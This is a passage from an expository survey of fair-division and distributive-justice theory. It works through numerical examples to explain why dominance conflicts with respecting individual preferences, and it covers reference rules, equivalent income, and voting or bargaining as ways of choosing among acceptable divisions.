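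## Why dominance and respect for each person's ranking conflict, 1979–2013

Most people in these disputes assumed that someone with more of every good has a larger share than someone with less. Rawls used this assumption in *A Theory of Justice* to simplify the indexing problem. He argued that the index needs weights only for the least advantaged, because better-off groups often have more of each primary good. The assumption looks neutral because it doesn't depend on how much weight anyone gives to each good.

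Dominance conflicts with letting each person's own conception of the good settle which situations are better for that person. Gibbard ran into a version of this problem in 1979, when his restatement of the difference principle conflicted with the Pareto principle. Sen hoped to avoid such difficulties with his intersection approach, which makes only the comparisons that all admissible weightings agree on. But Brun and Tungodden (2004) showed in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* that this approach is also incompatible with the Pareto principle unless everyone has identical preferences.

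### Four comparisons in a circle

The simplest proof came later, in Tungodden and Vallentyne's *Liberal Resourcism* (2013). They use "advantage" for whatever justice should distribute fairly. Advantage depends on both a bundle of goods and the person who has it, so we can ask whether Ada with one bundle has more advantage than Bela with another. Their proof needs three assumptions.

First, if a person prefers one bundle to another, the preferred bundle gives that person more advantage, and at least two people rank some pair of bundles differently. Second, two people with the same bundle have the same advantage. This follows from dominance if anyone with at least as much of every good has at least as much advantage, because each of two identical bundles contains at least as much of every good as the other. Third, comparisons of advantage are consistent. If each position in a chain has at least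 as much advantage as the next, and at least one has more, the chain can't lead back to its starting point.

Now suppose that person *i* prefers bundle *x* to bundle *y*, and person *j* prefers *y* to *x*. Write (*x*, *i*) for person *i* with bundle *x*. Then:

1. (*x*, *i*) has more advantage than (*y*, *i*), because *i* prefers *x*.
2. (*y*, *i*) has the same advantage as (*y*, *j*), because the bundles are the same.
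3. (*y*, *j*) has more advantage than (*x*, *j*), because *j* prefers *y*.
4. (*x*, *j*) has the same advantage as (*x*, *i*), because the bundles are the same.

Together, these comparisons form a cycle:

$$(x,i)\succ(y,i)\sim(y,j)\succ(x,j)\sim(x,i).$$

Person *i* with *x* would have more advantage than person *i* with *x*, which is impossible.

Ada and Bela from the four-person example are enough to show the conflict. Let *x* be 8 units of money with trait level 1, and *y* be 4 units with level 3. Ada values *x* at 9 and *y* at 7, while Bela values *x* at 11 and *y* at 13. Ada therefore has more advantage with *x* than with *y*. Bela has as much advantage with *y* as Ada does with *y*, but less with *x* than with *y*. It follows that Ada has more advantage with *x* than Bela does with *x*, even though the bundle is the same.

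The proof doesn't compare anyone's happiness, and it doesn't assume that every pair of situations has a ranking. Leaving difficult pairs unranked, as Sen recommended, doesn't help, because each comparison in the cycle is required by one of the first two assumptions.

The obvious response is to give up the second assumption, because the same bundle may suit one person better than another if they want different things. We could still keep a weaker kind of dominance, which applies only when one person has strictly more of every good than another.

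### Strictly more of everything

The conflict survives this change if people's rankings are continuous, meaning that a preference for one bundle over another doesn't disappear when the bundles change by a tiny amount. Start again with *i*, who prefers *x* to *y*, and *j*, who prefers *y* to *x*. Take a little of every good away from *y* and call the result *w*. Add a little of every good to *x* and call the result *z*. If the changes are small enough, *j* still prefers *w* to *z*. Then:

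1. (*w*, *j*) has more advantage than (*z*, *j*), because *j* prefers *w*.
2. (*z*, *j*) has at least as much as (*x*, *i*), because *z* contains more of every good than *x*.
3. (*x*, *i*) has more than (*y*, *i*), because *i* prefers *x*.
4. (*y*, *i*) has at least as much as (*w*, *j*), because *y* contains more of every good than *w*.

This is again a cycle, and it doesn't require comparing two people with identical bundles. Ada and Bela again provide an example if the trait can take values between whole levels. Let *w* be 3.9 units of money with level 2.9, and *z* be 8.1 units with level 1.1. Bela values *w* at 12.6 and *z* at 11.4, and so still prefers *w*.

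Continuity rules out giving one good absolute priority over another. If the slightest gain in health outweighed any loss of money, a tiny reduction in the healthier bundle could reverse a person's ranking. Tungodden and Vallentyne find such priorities implausible. Rawls's priority for basic liberties doesn't avoid the conflict, because he wanted everyone to have the same liberties and didn't suggest ranking income and the powers of office in this way.

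Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu had already found the conflict in comparisons of living standards in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings* (2007). In their later work, one finely divisible good is enough to produce the conflict if a person with more of it and the same amount of everything else counts as at least as well off. We can therefore leave Ada's and Bela's trait levels at 1 and 3 and change only the money.

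Pattanaik and Xu examined a seemingly sensible compromise. If one person is healthier, better educated and better nourished than another, that person has the higher standard of living. If one is healthier and the other better educated, their own values or the norms of their communities decide who ranks higher. Pattanaik and Xu called even the slightest dependence on differences in these values or norms "minimal relativism", and it is enough to create a conflict with dominance.

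The same compromise fails in ordinary decisions. Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, borrow an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare about someone choosing a car by comfort and style. If one car is better in both respects, this person prefers it. Otherwise comfort matters more for a Mercedes and style matters more for a Bentley. Suppose the choice is between these four cars:

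| Car | Comfort | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable Mercedes | 8 | 4 |
| Stylish Mercedes | 4 | 8 |
| Stylish Bentley | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Comfortable Bentley | 8.1 | 4.1 |

The buyer prefers the comfortable Mercedes to the stylish one, and the stylish Bentley to the comfortable one. But in both respects, the stylish Mercedes is better than the stylish Bentley, and the comfortable Bentley is better than the comfortable Mercedes. Each car in the table therefore ranks above the one below it, and the last ranks above the first. The make of the car corresponds to the person in the earlier proofs.

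### The apple lover and the orange lover

Tungodden and Vallentyne conclude that we should give up dominance between people with different preferences. Besides the cycles, they give the example of one person who has 100 oranges and 1 apple but cares almost only about apples, and another who has 99 oranges and no apples but cares almost only about oranges. The first person has more of both fruits, but it seems wrong to say that they have the larger share, since they have hardly any of what they want and the other has plenty.

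Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, explains that the conflict arises because a person with more of everything may be far from their ideal mix of goods, while a person with less may be close to theirs. The apple lover might gladly exchange the whole bundle for five apples that the orange lover would consider almost worthless.

The easy reply for fruit is that the apple lover can sell oranges and buy apples, and 100 oranges and an apple will fetch more than 99 oranges. This doesn't work for health, talent or a service that nobody can resell. Someone with an excellent memory and poor eyesight can't trade one for the other, even if they want to be a painter.

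Another reply is that justice should concern what people can choose, not what they end up with. A city with 100 theaters and one hiking trail offers more of both than a city with 99 theaters and no trails, and a hiker in the first city can at least choose between the theaters and the trail. Fleurbaey agrees that a badly composed set of options is less bad than a badly composed bundle. But he shows that the same conflict arises for sets, and he sees no reason why people like the hiker, who would have preferred more trails, shouldn't have a say in what their options contain.

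Van Parijs's real freedom covers whatever people *might* want to do, so he could count the theaters as an advantage for the hiker. That would preserve dominance but sometimes overrule what the hiker wants now.

Rawls could make a similar choice and say that an index of primary goods was never meant to follow each person's ranking. He wanted a measure that citizens can check in public. Tungodden and Vallentyne doubt that basic principles of justice need to be public in this way. Even if the principles do, what a person buys when prices are equal reveals their ranking, and brain scans might one day reveal it too, so in Tungodden and Vallentyne's view facts about a person's ranking may be no less public in principle than facts about the person's kidneys.

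If Rawls did keep dominance, the measure of advantage would not depend on people's preferences at all. Fleurbaey proves that when dominance holds for all bundles and advantage changes gradually as bundles change, the same bundle gives everyone the same advantage, whatever they want from life. A change that everybody prefers could then count as making the worst-off worse off. Rawls was prepared to accept conflicts with the Pareto principle, so Tungodden and Vallentyne overstate their result when they say it rules out his approach. But their result does rule out the version in which the index also reflects each citizen's own ranking.

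### When transfers make a circle

The conflict also affects how we judge attempts to reduce inequality. When money is the only good, economists usually regard a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as an improvement, provided the giver doesn't end up the poorer of the two. In *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) extend this rule to several goods, counting a transfer as an improvement if the giver has more of every good than the receiver and the transfer doesn't reverse this.

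The rule is compatible with the Pareto principle if everyone has the same preferences, but it can conflict with it as soon as two people's preferences differ. Take Eli and Fay, who earlier bid for computing time and farmland. Eli values a unit of computing twice as much as a unit of land, and Fay does the reverse. Here are four ways of dividing the two goods between them:

| Division | Eli's computing, land | Fay's computing, land | Eli's valuation of own bundle | Fay's valuation of own bundle |
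|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 0 | 20, 10 | 32 | 40 |
| B | 17, 4 | 19, 6 | 38 | 31 |
| C | 10, 20 | 0, 16 | 40 | 32 |
| D | 6, 19 | 4, 17 | 31 | 38 |

In A, Fay has more of both goods. If Fay gives Eli 1 unit of computing and 4 of land, the result is B, and Fay still has more of both. Under the transfer rule, B is therefore at least as good as A. In C, Eli has more of both goods. If Eli gives Fay 4 units of computing and 1 of land, the result is D, so D is at least as good as C.

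But Eli and Fay both prefer A to D and C to B. The comparisons therefore form a cycle: B is at least as good as A, A is better than D, D is at least as good as C, and C is better than B. This happens because Fay gives away mostly land and Eli gives away mostly computing, and in each case that is the good the giver wants more and the receiver wants less.

Giving either principle priority and using the other only to settle the remaining cases doesn't remove the cycle, because the two principles don't contradict each other about any single pair in this example.

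A and B divide 36 units of computing and 10 of land, while C and D divide 10 units of computing and 36 of land. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that the conflict does not arise when two people share a fixed stock of goods. With three or more people, it can arise even when the stock is fixed.

They still think comparing bundles directly, without asking about preferences, is useful when nobody has reliable information about what people want, or when it would be wrong to use that information. Many countries, for instance, have no market for postgraduate education that would show how much people value it. A black market in kidneys shows how little money some poor people will accept for one, but few of us would want a government to take that price as a guide to fair shares.

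### Comparing people whose preferences match

After rejecting dominance, Tungodden and Vallentyne look for comparisons that respect everyone's ranking and don't produce a cycle. They begin with people whose rankings are identical. Two such people have the same advantage if they have the same bundle, and one has more advantage if they have more of some goods and no less of the others. These comparisons meet both conditions because there is only one ranking to respect.

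Tungodden and Vallentyne next consider people who want different goods but rank bundles in the same pattern. Suppose one person thinks an orange is worth two apples, and another thinks an apple is worth two oranges. If we swap the names of the fruits, the first person's ranking becomes the second's. They argue that the first person has the same advantage with two apples and one orange as the second has with one apple and two oranges. Saying otherwise would favor people who like one kind of fruit.

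Eli and Fay match in this way, so we can apply the method to their divisions. In division B, Eli has 17 units of computing and 4 of land. The matching bundle for Fay is 4 units of computing and 17 of land. Fay values that bundle at 38 and the bundle Fay actually has at only 31. Eli therefore has more advantage than Fay, even though Fay has more of both goods. Fay had more advantage in A, so the transfer reversed which of them has more. The transfer from C to D does the same.

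The choice of units doesn't affect such a comparison. If we counted computing in half-units, Eli's 17 would become 34, and we would have to convert it back to the original unit before swapping it with the figure for land. The comparison requires only that the two rankings mirror each other in some set of units.

This method is consistent, and it is neutral between people who want computing and people who want land. But it ignores how scarce these goods are. Suppose there are 12 units of computing and 24 of land. In Dworkin's auction with equal tokens, computing would cost twice as much as land. Eli would buy all the computing and Fay all the land. Eli would value his bundle at 24 and Fay would value hers at 48, so by the matching method Fay has more advantage. Moving 8 units of land to Eli would make them equal, with each valuing their own bundle at 32. Dworkin would object that Eli wants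 something scarcer and should bear the cost. Someone who thinks people can't help what they want may find the matching method fairer.

Its more serious weakness is that it rarely applies. Real people's rankings are seldom mirror images of each other, and some goods can't exchange roles. Leisure and income can't, because a person can have at most 24 hours of leisure in a day, while income has no such limit. The same problem arises in the four-person example if the trait is health, which has a top level. We can then compare Ada with Cai and Bela with Dora, because each pair shares a ranking, but we can't compare Ada with Bela or Dora, even if all four have the same amount of money.

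Tungodden and Vallentyne call this incompleteness radical and look for ways to reduce it. They see no neutral reason to compare people whose rankings match only roughly. Using the comparisons that everyone agrees on would bring back dominance and therefore the cycles. In their view, then, Sen's intersection approach makes too many comparisons. Choosing one reference ranking or reference bundle for everyone would remove the incompleteness but violate at least one of their conditions. They admit that their theory can't guide social policy unless someone can extend it.

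### Unanimous preference has the same problem

Van Parijs counts only rankings that people in a society actually have, so unanimous agreement is more common under his test than under Sen's approach. Using his test to rank people by advantage would only add to the comparisons that lead to cycles. When everyone wants more of every good, they all prefer a bundle that contains more of everything. A rule that whoever has the unanimously preferred bundle is better off therefore includes dominance and produces the same cycles. Fleurbaey takes his result as a reason to doubt that unanimous preference for a bundle shows that whoever has it is better off.

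Under Van Parijs's test, Ada has a reason to object to Cai's endowment if she prefers it to her own and nobody else in the society disagrees. The test doesn't require establishing how much advantage either of them has.

In the fruit example, everyone prefers the apple lover's 100 oranges and an apple to the orange lover's 99 oranges, so the orange lover has a complaint under undominated diversity. Moving one orange to the orange lover resolves it, because the apple lover then has 99 oranges and an apple, the orange lover has 100 oranges, and each prefers their own bundle. This is a reasonable remedy, but it is odd that the apple lover has to give something up when they already have so little of what they want.

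The two approaches can disagree more sharply, as they do about the insurance policies that Ada, Bela, Cai and Dora would each have bought for themselves. Those policies gave them 6, 8, 4 and 2 units of money. Ada and Cai have the same ranking and both value their own situation at 7. Bela and Dora also share a ranking and both value theirs at 11. By Tungodden and Vallentyne's method, we can detect no inequality. But this division fails undominated diversity, because all four prefer Bela's position to Ada's.

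Undominated diversity has the opposite fault when the shares are 7, 7, 3 and 3. It allows this division even though Bela and Dora have the same conception of the good and agree that Bela is worse off, because Ada's and Cai's opinions override Bela's complaint. This is hard to accept if we think people who want the same things from life should be the easiest to compare.

### Marking divisions as acceptable

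A test can also mark some divisions as acceptable and leave the rest unranked. Used this way, undominated diversity avoids the cycles and can be compatible with efficiency.

If all the goods are transferable, a market that starts with equal incomes produces an efficient, envy-free division under standard assumptions. Every envy-free division passes undominated diversity, so at least one efficient division is acceptable.

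According to *On the Existence of Pareto Efficient and Envy-Free Allocations* (Cole and Tao, 2019), an allocation that is both efficient and envy-free may not exist even with two people and two items, whether or not the items can be split. But there is always a lottery that is efficient and envy-free when judged before the draw, given some conditions on which assignments are allowed.

But transferable goods aren't essential. The four-person example has no envy-free division, but every division with a gap from 2 to 6 satisfies undominated diversity. Those divisions are also efficient when they use up the whole fund, because giving one person more money means giving someone else less.

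The trouble returns if we try to turn the list of acceptable divisions into a complete ranking. Here are two stocks of computing and land, with two ways for Eli and Fay to divide each of them:

| Division | Total computing, land | Eli's computing, land | Fay's computing, land | Eli's valuation of own bundle | Fay's valuation of own bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 24, 48 | 24, 18 | 0, 30 | 66 | 60 |
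| Q | 24, 48 | 23, 15 | 1, 33 | 61 | 67 |
| R | 48, 24 | 30, 0 | 18, 24 | 60 | 66 |
| S | 48, 24 | 33, 1 | 15, 23 | 67 | 61 |

P and R are efficient and free of envy, so they are acceptable. Q and S are wasteful, because Fay could trade Eli a unit of computing for a unit of land and both would gain. Suppose a ranking places each acceptable division at least as high as any other division of the same stock. Then P is at least as good as Q, and R is at least as good as S. But Eli and Fay both prefer Q to R and S to P, which completes another cycle.

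Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that this problem is general. No ranking can both respect the Pareto principle and put the efficient, undominated divisions on top for every possible stock of goods. Their definition of "undominated" requires only that nobody has more of everything than someone else, but P and R also meet Van Parijs's stricter test. Marking P and R as acceptable doesn't create this problem, because each judgment concerns a single stock and nobody has to compare P with S.

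But governments often have to choose between policies that all fail the test. In the four-person example, the legislature might be able to agree only on a gap of 0 or a gap of 1. Everyone prefers Cai's endowment to Ada's in both cases, so neither division is acceptable. We would still like to call a gap of 1 better, because it gives more to people whom everyone considers worse off.

We can safely say so here because the society can move only money. A transfer leaves the total unchanged. A change that everyone prefers raises the total, because people's traits stay the same and so each person must get more money. No chain of steps that includes such a change can therefore return to where it began.

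That guarantee no longer holds once a policy also affects people's health or the services they receive. The legislature may then face a choice like the one between Q and R, where the acceptable division is worse for everyone. Fleurbaey and Trannoy construct a ranking that avoids the cycle, but they must first fix the proportions in which the goods are available, which means choosing a standard bundle for everyone.

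## Rules that fill the gaps, from 1994

A treasury has to pay people definite amounts, but in the four-person example undominated diversity allows any gap from 2 to 6, so somebody still has to pick one. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing the gap since 1994, when Marc Fleurbaey proved that no rule can satisfy every requirement people might set for it.

The two aims that clashed under no-envy were to compensate fully for different traits among people who want the same things, and to give equal money to people with equal traits. No rule can guarantee both when people want different things.

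In 1997 Yves Sprumont suggested relaxing the second aim, so that people with the same traits may get different amounts as long as one doesn't get more than the average share while the other gets less. Fleurbaey and Maniquet prove that full compensation can conflict even with this weaker aim. In their example, four people, Gil, Hana, Ivo and Jun, share 4 units of money, so the average is 1. Gil and Hana have the same traits, and so do Ivo and Jun. Gil and Ivo want the same things from life, but Ivo needs a quarter more money than Gil to be equally well placed. Hana and Jun also want the same things as each other, but Hana needs a quarter more than Jun.

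If Gil gets more than 1, Ivo does too, and Hana and Jun must each get at least 1, so the total is above 4. If Gil gets less than 1, Hana can get at most 1, which leaves Jun below 1 and Ivo at 1 or less, so some money is left over. If Gil gets exactly 1, Ivo gets 1.25, Jun at least 1 and Hana at least 1.25, so the total is again above 4.

### One preference for everyone

A reference rule completes the comparison by applying one standard preference or one standard endowment to everyone. With a standard preference, officials judge all four situations by the same weight, whatever weights the four people hold. If that weight is 2, every situation scores 9 when the shares are 7, 7, 3 and 3.

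Ada and Bela get the same amount, as people with the same trait should. But by their own valuations, Bela gets too little compensation and Ada gets too much. Bela values Bela's situation at 10 and Dora's at 12, while Ada values Ada's situation at 8 and Cai's at 6. Van Parijs defended this kind of result in 1997, objecting that full compensation would make society accept two different evaluations of the same handicap.

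A standard weight of *w* produces a gap of 2*w*, so choosing a weight between 1 and 3 sets a point in the range. Weight 1 gives Van Parijs's own division of 6, 6, 4 and 4. If the standard is the actual ranking of someone in the society, and the fund is large enough, that person will find all the endowments equally good. No endowment can then be worse than another by everyone's ranking, so the division satisfies undominated diversity.

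Fleurbaey also proposed using everyone's ranking instead of singling out one person's. Society works out the division that each person's ranking would produce if it were the standard, and pays the average. Here the gaps are 2, 6, 2 and 6, so the average is 4, as with Dworkin's average level of cover. Fleurbaey and Maniquet mention that society could give minority views more or less weight in the average, but would then have to explain why.

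The standard can produce odd results when traits change. Suppose doctors offer Ada a free cure that raises her trait from 1 to 3. If she accepts and the standard weight is 2, the shares become 4 for Ada, 8 for Bela, and 4 each for Cai and Dora. Ada then values her situation at 7, down from 8, while the other three are better off, so she would do better to refuse the cure.

Everyone can even prefer a change that is worse for everyone by the standard weight. Suppose Ada and Cai each lose half a level of the trait and gain 0.75 units of money, while Bela and Dora each gain half a level and lose 1.25 units. All four gain 0.25 by their own weights but lose 0.25 by the standard weight.

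### One trait for everyone

The other kind of reference rule keeps each person's own ranking but uses one standard trait for everyone. For each person, we find the amount of money that, together with the standard trait, they would rank as equal to what they have now. The rule makes these amounts equal. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler introduced the idea in 1978 under the name egalitarian equivalence.

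If the standard trait is 3, Cai and Dora already have it, so their amounts equal their money. The amount is money minus 2 for Ada and money minus 6 for Bela. With a fund of 20, the common amount is 3, so Ada gets 5, Bela 9, Cai 3 and Dora 3. If the standard trait is 1, the common amount is 7 and the shares are 7, 7, 5 and 1.

Both divisions compensate fully. Under the first, Ada and Cai each value their situations at 6, and Bela and Dora value theirs at 12. A cure for Ada would also make all four better off. But the first division pays Bela 4 more than Ada, who has the same trait, and the second pays Cai 4 more than Dora. Everyone would prefer the larger payment, so both divisions violate undominated diversity.

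The choice of standard also favors some conceptions of the good. Bela and Dora, who care a lot about the trait, together receive 12 of the 20 units with a standard of 3 and 8 with a standard of 1. A standard of 2 gives each pair 10, in shares of 6, 8, 4 and 2. These are the same amounts the four would have had under the insurance policies each would have bought.

According to Fleurbaey (2012), the rule based on a standard preference gives equal money to people with equal traits, but it guarantees full compensation only when everyone's ranking matches the standard. The rule based on a standard trait always guarantees full compensation, but it guarantees equal money for equal traits only when everyone's trait matches the standard. For example, if all four people had level 1 and the standard stayed at 3, Bela would still get 4 more than Ada under this second rule.

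### Counting complaints

A rule can choose a division without any standard. Iturbe-Ormaetxe and Nieto's *On fair allocations and monetary compensations* (1996) builds such a rule from its tests, which vary how many people must share a complaint. The rule chooses the division where the most widely shared complaint has the fewest supporters, counting only complaints that the person concerned shares. If an envy-free division exists, the rule chooses it, since nobody then has a complaint.

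In the three-person example, the people would need 2, 1 and 2/3 units of money respectively to make up for a lower trait level. Undominated diversity allows any money gap from 2/3 to 2. The rule sets the gap at 1, the middle of the three amounts, because with any other gap two of the three people would agree that it was too large or that it was too small.

Among our four people, the two middle answers are 2 and 6, so the rule allows any gap in that range. With a fifth person, it picks one gap. Adding Eli, who doesn't mind the trait, makes the gap exactly 2, while adding someone with a weight of 5 instead would make it exactly 6. One newcomer matters this much only because the four are evenly divided; in a large population with many shades of opinion, one more person would hardly move the middle answer. This is an improvement on undominated diversity, which is sensitive to the most extreme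 opinion. But Iturbe-Ormaetxe and Nieto acknowledge that people who want the same things may still not end up equally well placed, which they accept in order to have an answer.

In 1990, Dimitrios Diamantaras and William Thomson proposed measuring each person's envy by the extra money they would need to stop envying others, then choosing the division that makes the largest such amount as small as possible. That amount is 4 units at a gap of 2 or 6, and 2 units, the lowest possible, at a gap of 4. Their rule therefore favors the middle of the range, but only if a unit of money that Bela lacks counts for as much as one that Cai lacks.

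### Ranking every division

A legislature that can agree only on a gap of 0 or a gap of 1 needs to know which is less bad. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, therefore look for complete rankings of all possible divisions, which they call social ordering functions. These rankings must respect unanimous preferences and must not compare people's happiness.

The conflict between the two aims carries over to rankings. Valletta (2007), in *A Fair Solution to the Compensation Problem*, proves this for transfers that reduce inequality. We can see the problem with our four people:

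| Step | Ada | Bela | Cai | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 6.1 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Bela gives Ada 0.4, Cai gives Dora 0.4 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Ada gives Cai 0.4, Dora gives Bela 0.4 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

In the first round of transfers, each giver has the same trait as the receiver but more money. In the second, each giver wants the same things as the receiver, and both agree that the giver is better off. Every transfer looks like an improvement, but after both rounds everyone has the same amount of money as at the start.

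Valletta gives priority to compensation and ranks divisions using a standard trait. He measures how well off each person is by the amount of money that, combined with the standard trait, would be as good for them as what they have. The better division is the one in which the worst-off person has the higher amount. With a standard trait of 1, an equal split gives amounts of 5, 5, 7 and 11. A gap of 1 gives 5.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 10.5, so it ranks higher because its lowest amount is 5.5 rather than 5.

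A ranking is also useful when the government lacks information. Doctors can measure a trait, but if Bela's payment were larger than Ada's, Ada could simply claim to mind the trait as much as Bela does. Valletta shows that the best policy then pays people with the same trait the same amount. For our four people, the result depends on the standard:

| Standard trait | Shares if the government knows the weights | Best shares if it sees only the traits |
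|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 7, 5, 1 | 6, 6, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 6, 8, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 3, 3 |
| 3 | 5, 9, 3, 3 | 8, 8, 2, 2 |

Every division in the last column satisfies undominated diversity. The government's ignorance removes the objection that Ada and Bela get different amounts, but the choice of standard still decides who gains. A standard of 1 gives Van Parijs's division, and a standard of 3 gives the one Bela would prefer.

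Valletta applies the analysis to disability benefits in Italy. When he wrote, people doctors assessed as less than 33% disabled got nothing, a monthly payment began at 74%, and people at 100% kept it permanently whatever their wealth. His results support a minimum threshold for receiving money, because a limited fund should go first to those who are worse off. They don't support the sudden jumps in benefits, which can give two people with quite different disabilities the same amount.

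Surprisingly, a ranking that respects people's preferences, shows some mild dislike of inequality and meets a few technical conditions must give absolute priority to the worst-off. With a standard of 1 and equal shares, for example, it would approve of taking 3 units from Dora to give Ada and Bela 0.1 each, even if the remaining 2.8 were lost. Fleurbaey and Maniquet reply that one needn't be a radical to accept this priority, because so much depends on how one identifies the worst-off. That is true, but it also makes the choice of standard more important, since the people whom the standard places last take precedence over everyone else.

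### How much a ranking needs to know

Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no method can rank every pair of options by people's preferences between just those two, respect unanimity, and avoid making one person a dictator. Fair rankings escape the theorem by using more information. Suppose Ada and Bela prefer a gap of 6, which pays them more, while Cai and Dora prefer a gap of 2. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2005) point out in *Do Irrelevant Commodities Matter?* that an even split like this doesn't provide enough information to rank the two. We also need to know how people compare these situations with others, such as life with the standard trait. Knowing the rate at which people would trade goods at the margin isn't enough either, according to *Arrovian aggregation in economic environments*.

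Arrow thought that if all the wine were destroyed, a taste for wine shouldn't affect how people share the bread. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma prove that even this modest restriction can make one person a dictator over many choices. They suggest comparing broad achievements like Sen's functionings instead of particular goods, since people can do without wine but not without nourishment.

When people can exchange all the goods, the usual standard is the fraction of the whole stock that each person values as highly as their own share. Suppose Eli and Fay share 12 units of computing and 24 of land, and the whole stock is worth 48 to Eli and 60 to Fay. In Dworkin's auction, Eli gets all the computing, which Eli values as highly as 50% of the stock, and Fay gets all the land, which Fay values as highly as 80%. Pazner and Schmeidler's ranking would move about 5.5 units of land to Eli, bringing both to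 about 62%. The main rival, which *Two Criteria for Social Decisions* (Fleurbaey 2004) calls the Walrasian criterion, allows for further trade at market prices and ranks the auction result first. The two rankings therefore differ on whether Eli should bear the full disadvantage of wanting the scarcer good.

Reviewing Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet's 2011 book *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, Adler finds it puzzling that the ranking depends on the stock at all. If someone discovered more land, the fairer of two divisions could become the less fair one, even though nobody's share or preferences had changed.

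### Equivalent income

In applied work, the standard-trait rule is called equivalent income. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, computes it by adjusting a person's ordinary income by what they would pay to have the standard level of everything else that matters to them, such as health.

Suppose two people each have 30,000 a year and the same poor health. One would give up 12,000 a year to be healthy and the other only 3,000, so their equivalent incomes are 18,000 and 27,000. A healthy person with 20,000 is better off than the first and worse off than the second.

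Researchers usually take good health as the standard. This favors people who care a lot about health, as a standard of 3 favored Bela and Dora, but there is a good reason for it. Two healthy people on the same income then count as equally well off, whereas if poor health were the standard, the one who would hate to be ill would count as richer. With equal shares and a standard trait of 1, for instance, Dora's amount was 11 and Cai's was 7, though they had the same money and the same trait.

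Ponthière (2020) shows a problem with equivalent income when people disagree about what makes life worth living. In one example, a healthy monk has an income of 5,000 and thinks life is worth living on anything above 2,000, while a healthy socialite has 15,000 and thinks it isn't worth living on less than 20,000. Equivalent income ranks the socialite higher, although only the monk finds life worth living. Ponthière proposes subtracting each person's own threshold, which gives the monk 3,000 and the socialite minus 5,000. The results match what each thinks of their own life, but they also give the socialite priority for having expensive standards, which Rawls and Dworkin wanted to avoid.

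The theory has had few applications, mainly because researchers need such detailed information about preferences, according to a review by da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues, *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (2026). In a 2025 survey of almost 2,000 people in France, reported in *Eliciting preferences for well-being measurement* (2025), da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues tried four ways of asking what health and social contact were worth. The answers differed greatly with the method.

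*Eliciting public preferences across health and wellbeing dimensions* reports an online study with about 3,360 respondents in each of two waves. Equivalent income varied by up to 10% between men and women and between age groups, and by up to 16% over time, possibly because of the pandemic. If a government applied average values to everyone because the differences between groups are this small, it would be using a standard preference after all, and individuals within a group can differ much more than the groups' averages do.

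### Comparing welfare after all

Richard Arneson proposed in 1989 that society should equalize people's opportunities for welfare, meaning their prospects of satisfying their preferences. Inequalities that result from people's voluntary choices would remain. His proposal would fill every gap, but it requires comparing one person's welfare with another's, which none of the rules so far requires.

Suppose the four people's sums measure their welfare, and none of them chose their weight or trait. Shares of 8, 6, 6 and 0 make all the sums equal to 9. If we halve Bela's and Dora's sums, their rankings stay the same, but equal welfare now requires shares of 5, 9, 3 and 3. Bela gets 6 units on one scale and 9 on the other, and we can't determine from the rankings which scale is right.

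Adler would prefer to use comparable welfare if someone could measure it. Society could then give extra weight to the worse off without giving them absolute priority, and the ranking would not depend on the stock of goods. But he concedes that no method, including his own, of measuring welfare across people with different preferences has won general acceptance. Until one does, a treasury that adopts equal opportunity for welfare will have to choose which scale of welfare to use, just as it had to choose among standards before.

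### Voting, lotteries and bargaining

A society could also leave the range open and choose a division within it by a procedure that everyone accepts. Majority voting is the obvious candidate, but it needs limits. If the four could vote on any division of the fund, three of them could always take the fourth's share, and a different three could then overturn the result. If they vote only on a gap between 2 and 6, nobody can end up with less than 2.

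Even then, the outcome depends on what people vote about. If everyone votes for their own income, Ada and Bela want a gap of 6 and Cai and Dora want 2. Only the number of people with each trait matters, not how much anyone cares about it. People with a disability are often a minority, so they would regularly get the smallest gap, even if most voters thought the disability was severe. People could instead vote on how much money would make up for the trait. Ada and Cai would answer 2, Bela and Dora would answer 6, and the median answer would decide. Iturbe-Ormaetxe and Nieto compare their own rule to a voting method that chooses the option with the smallest majority against it.

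A coin toss between gaps of 2 and 6 gives each side a chance and gives the four people 7, 7, 3 and 3 on average. *On Interim Envy-Free Allocation Lotteries (2021)* treats freedom from envy before a draw as a very weak requirement and freedom from envy afterward as too strict, and studies a requirement in between. In our example, even the weak requirement cannot be met if people judge lotteries by their average sums, because the average gap would again have to be both 2 and 6. The coin toss is still impartial between the two sides, but before the toss it leaves the same two people envious as paying 7, 7, 3 and 3 outright, and it adds risk.

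The result of bargaining depends on what happens if the talks fail. If nobody gets any money without an agreement, John Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains, gives each person 5 units. The trait being compensated for doesn't affect this split, because people keep it whether or not they agree, so the split fails undominated diversity. If Cai and Dora start with the whole fund, they have no reason to agree to anything. Bargaining is more useful when people can trade things they value differently, as in proposals to bargain over the shape of a whole society.

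A fair procedure can make it unnecessary to rank the acceptable divisions. If the four vote for a gap of 2, Bela can accept the result without agreeing that Cai was worse off, just as people accept election results without changing their minds. But we still have to judge which divisions to put on the ballot, because a majority could also vote for a gap of 0, which everyone agrees leaves Ada and Bela worse off. We also have to decide what question to put to the voters. Asking how much money would make up for the trait fits the dispute better than a vote on incomes, but it works only if people answer honestly, and Ada, who would accept 2, gains by saying 6.

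## Learning what people actually value, 2007–2026

Every rule in the four-person example takes the weights as given. A real treasury would have to learn them, often by asking people whose payments depend on their answers.

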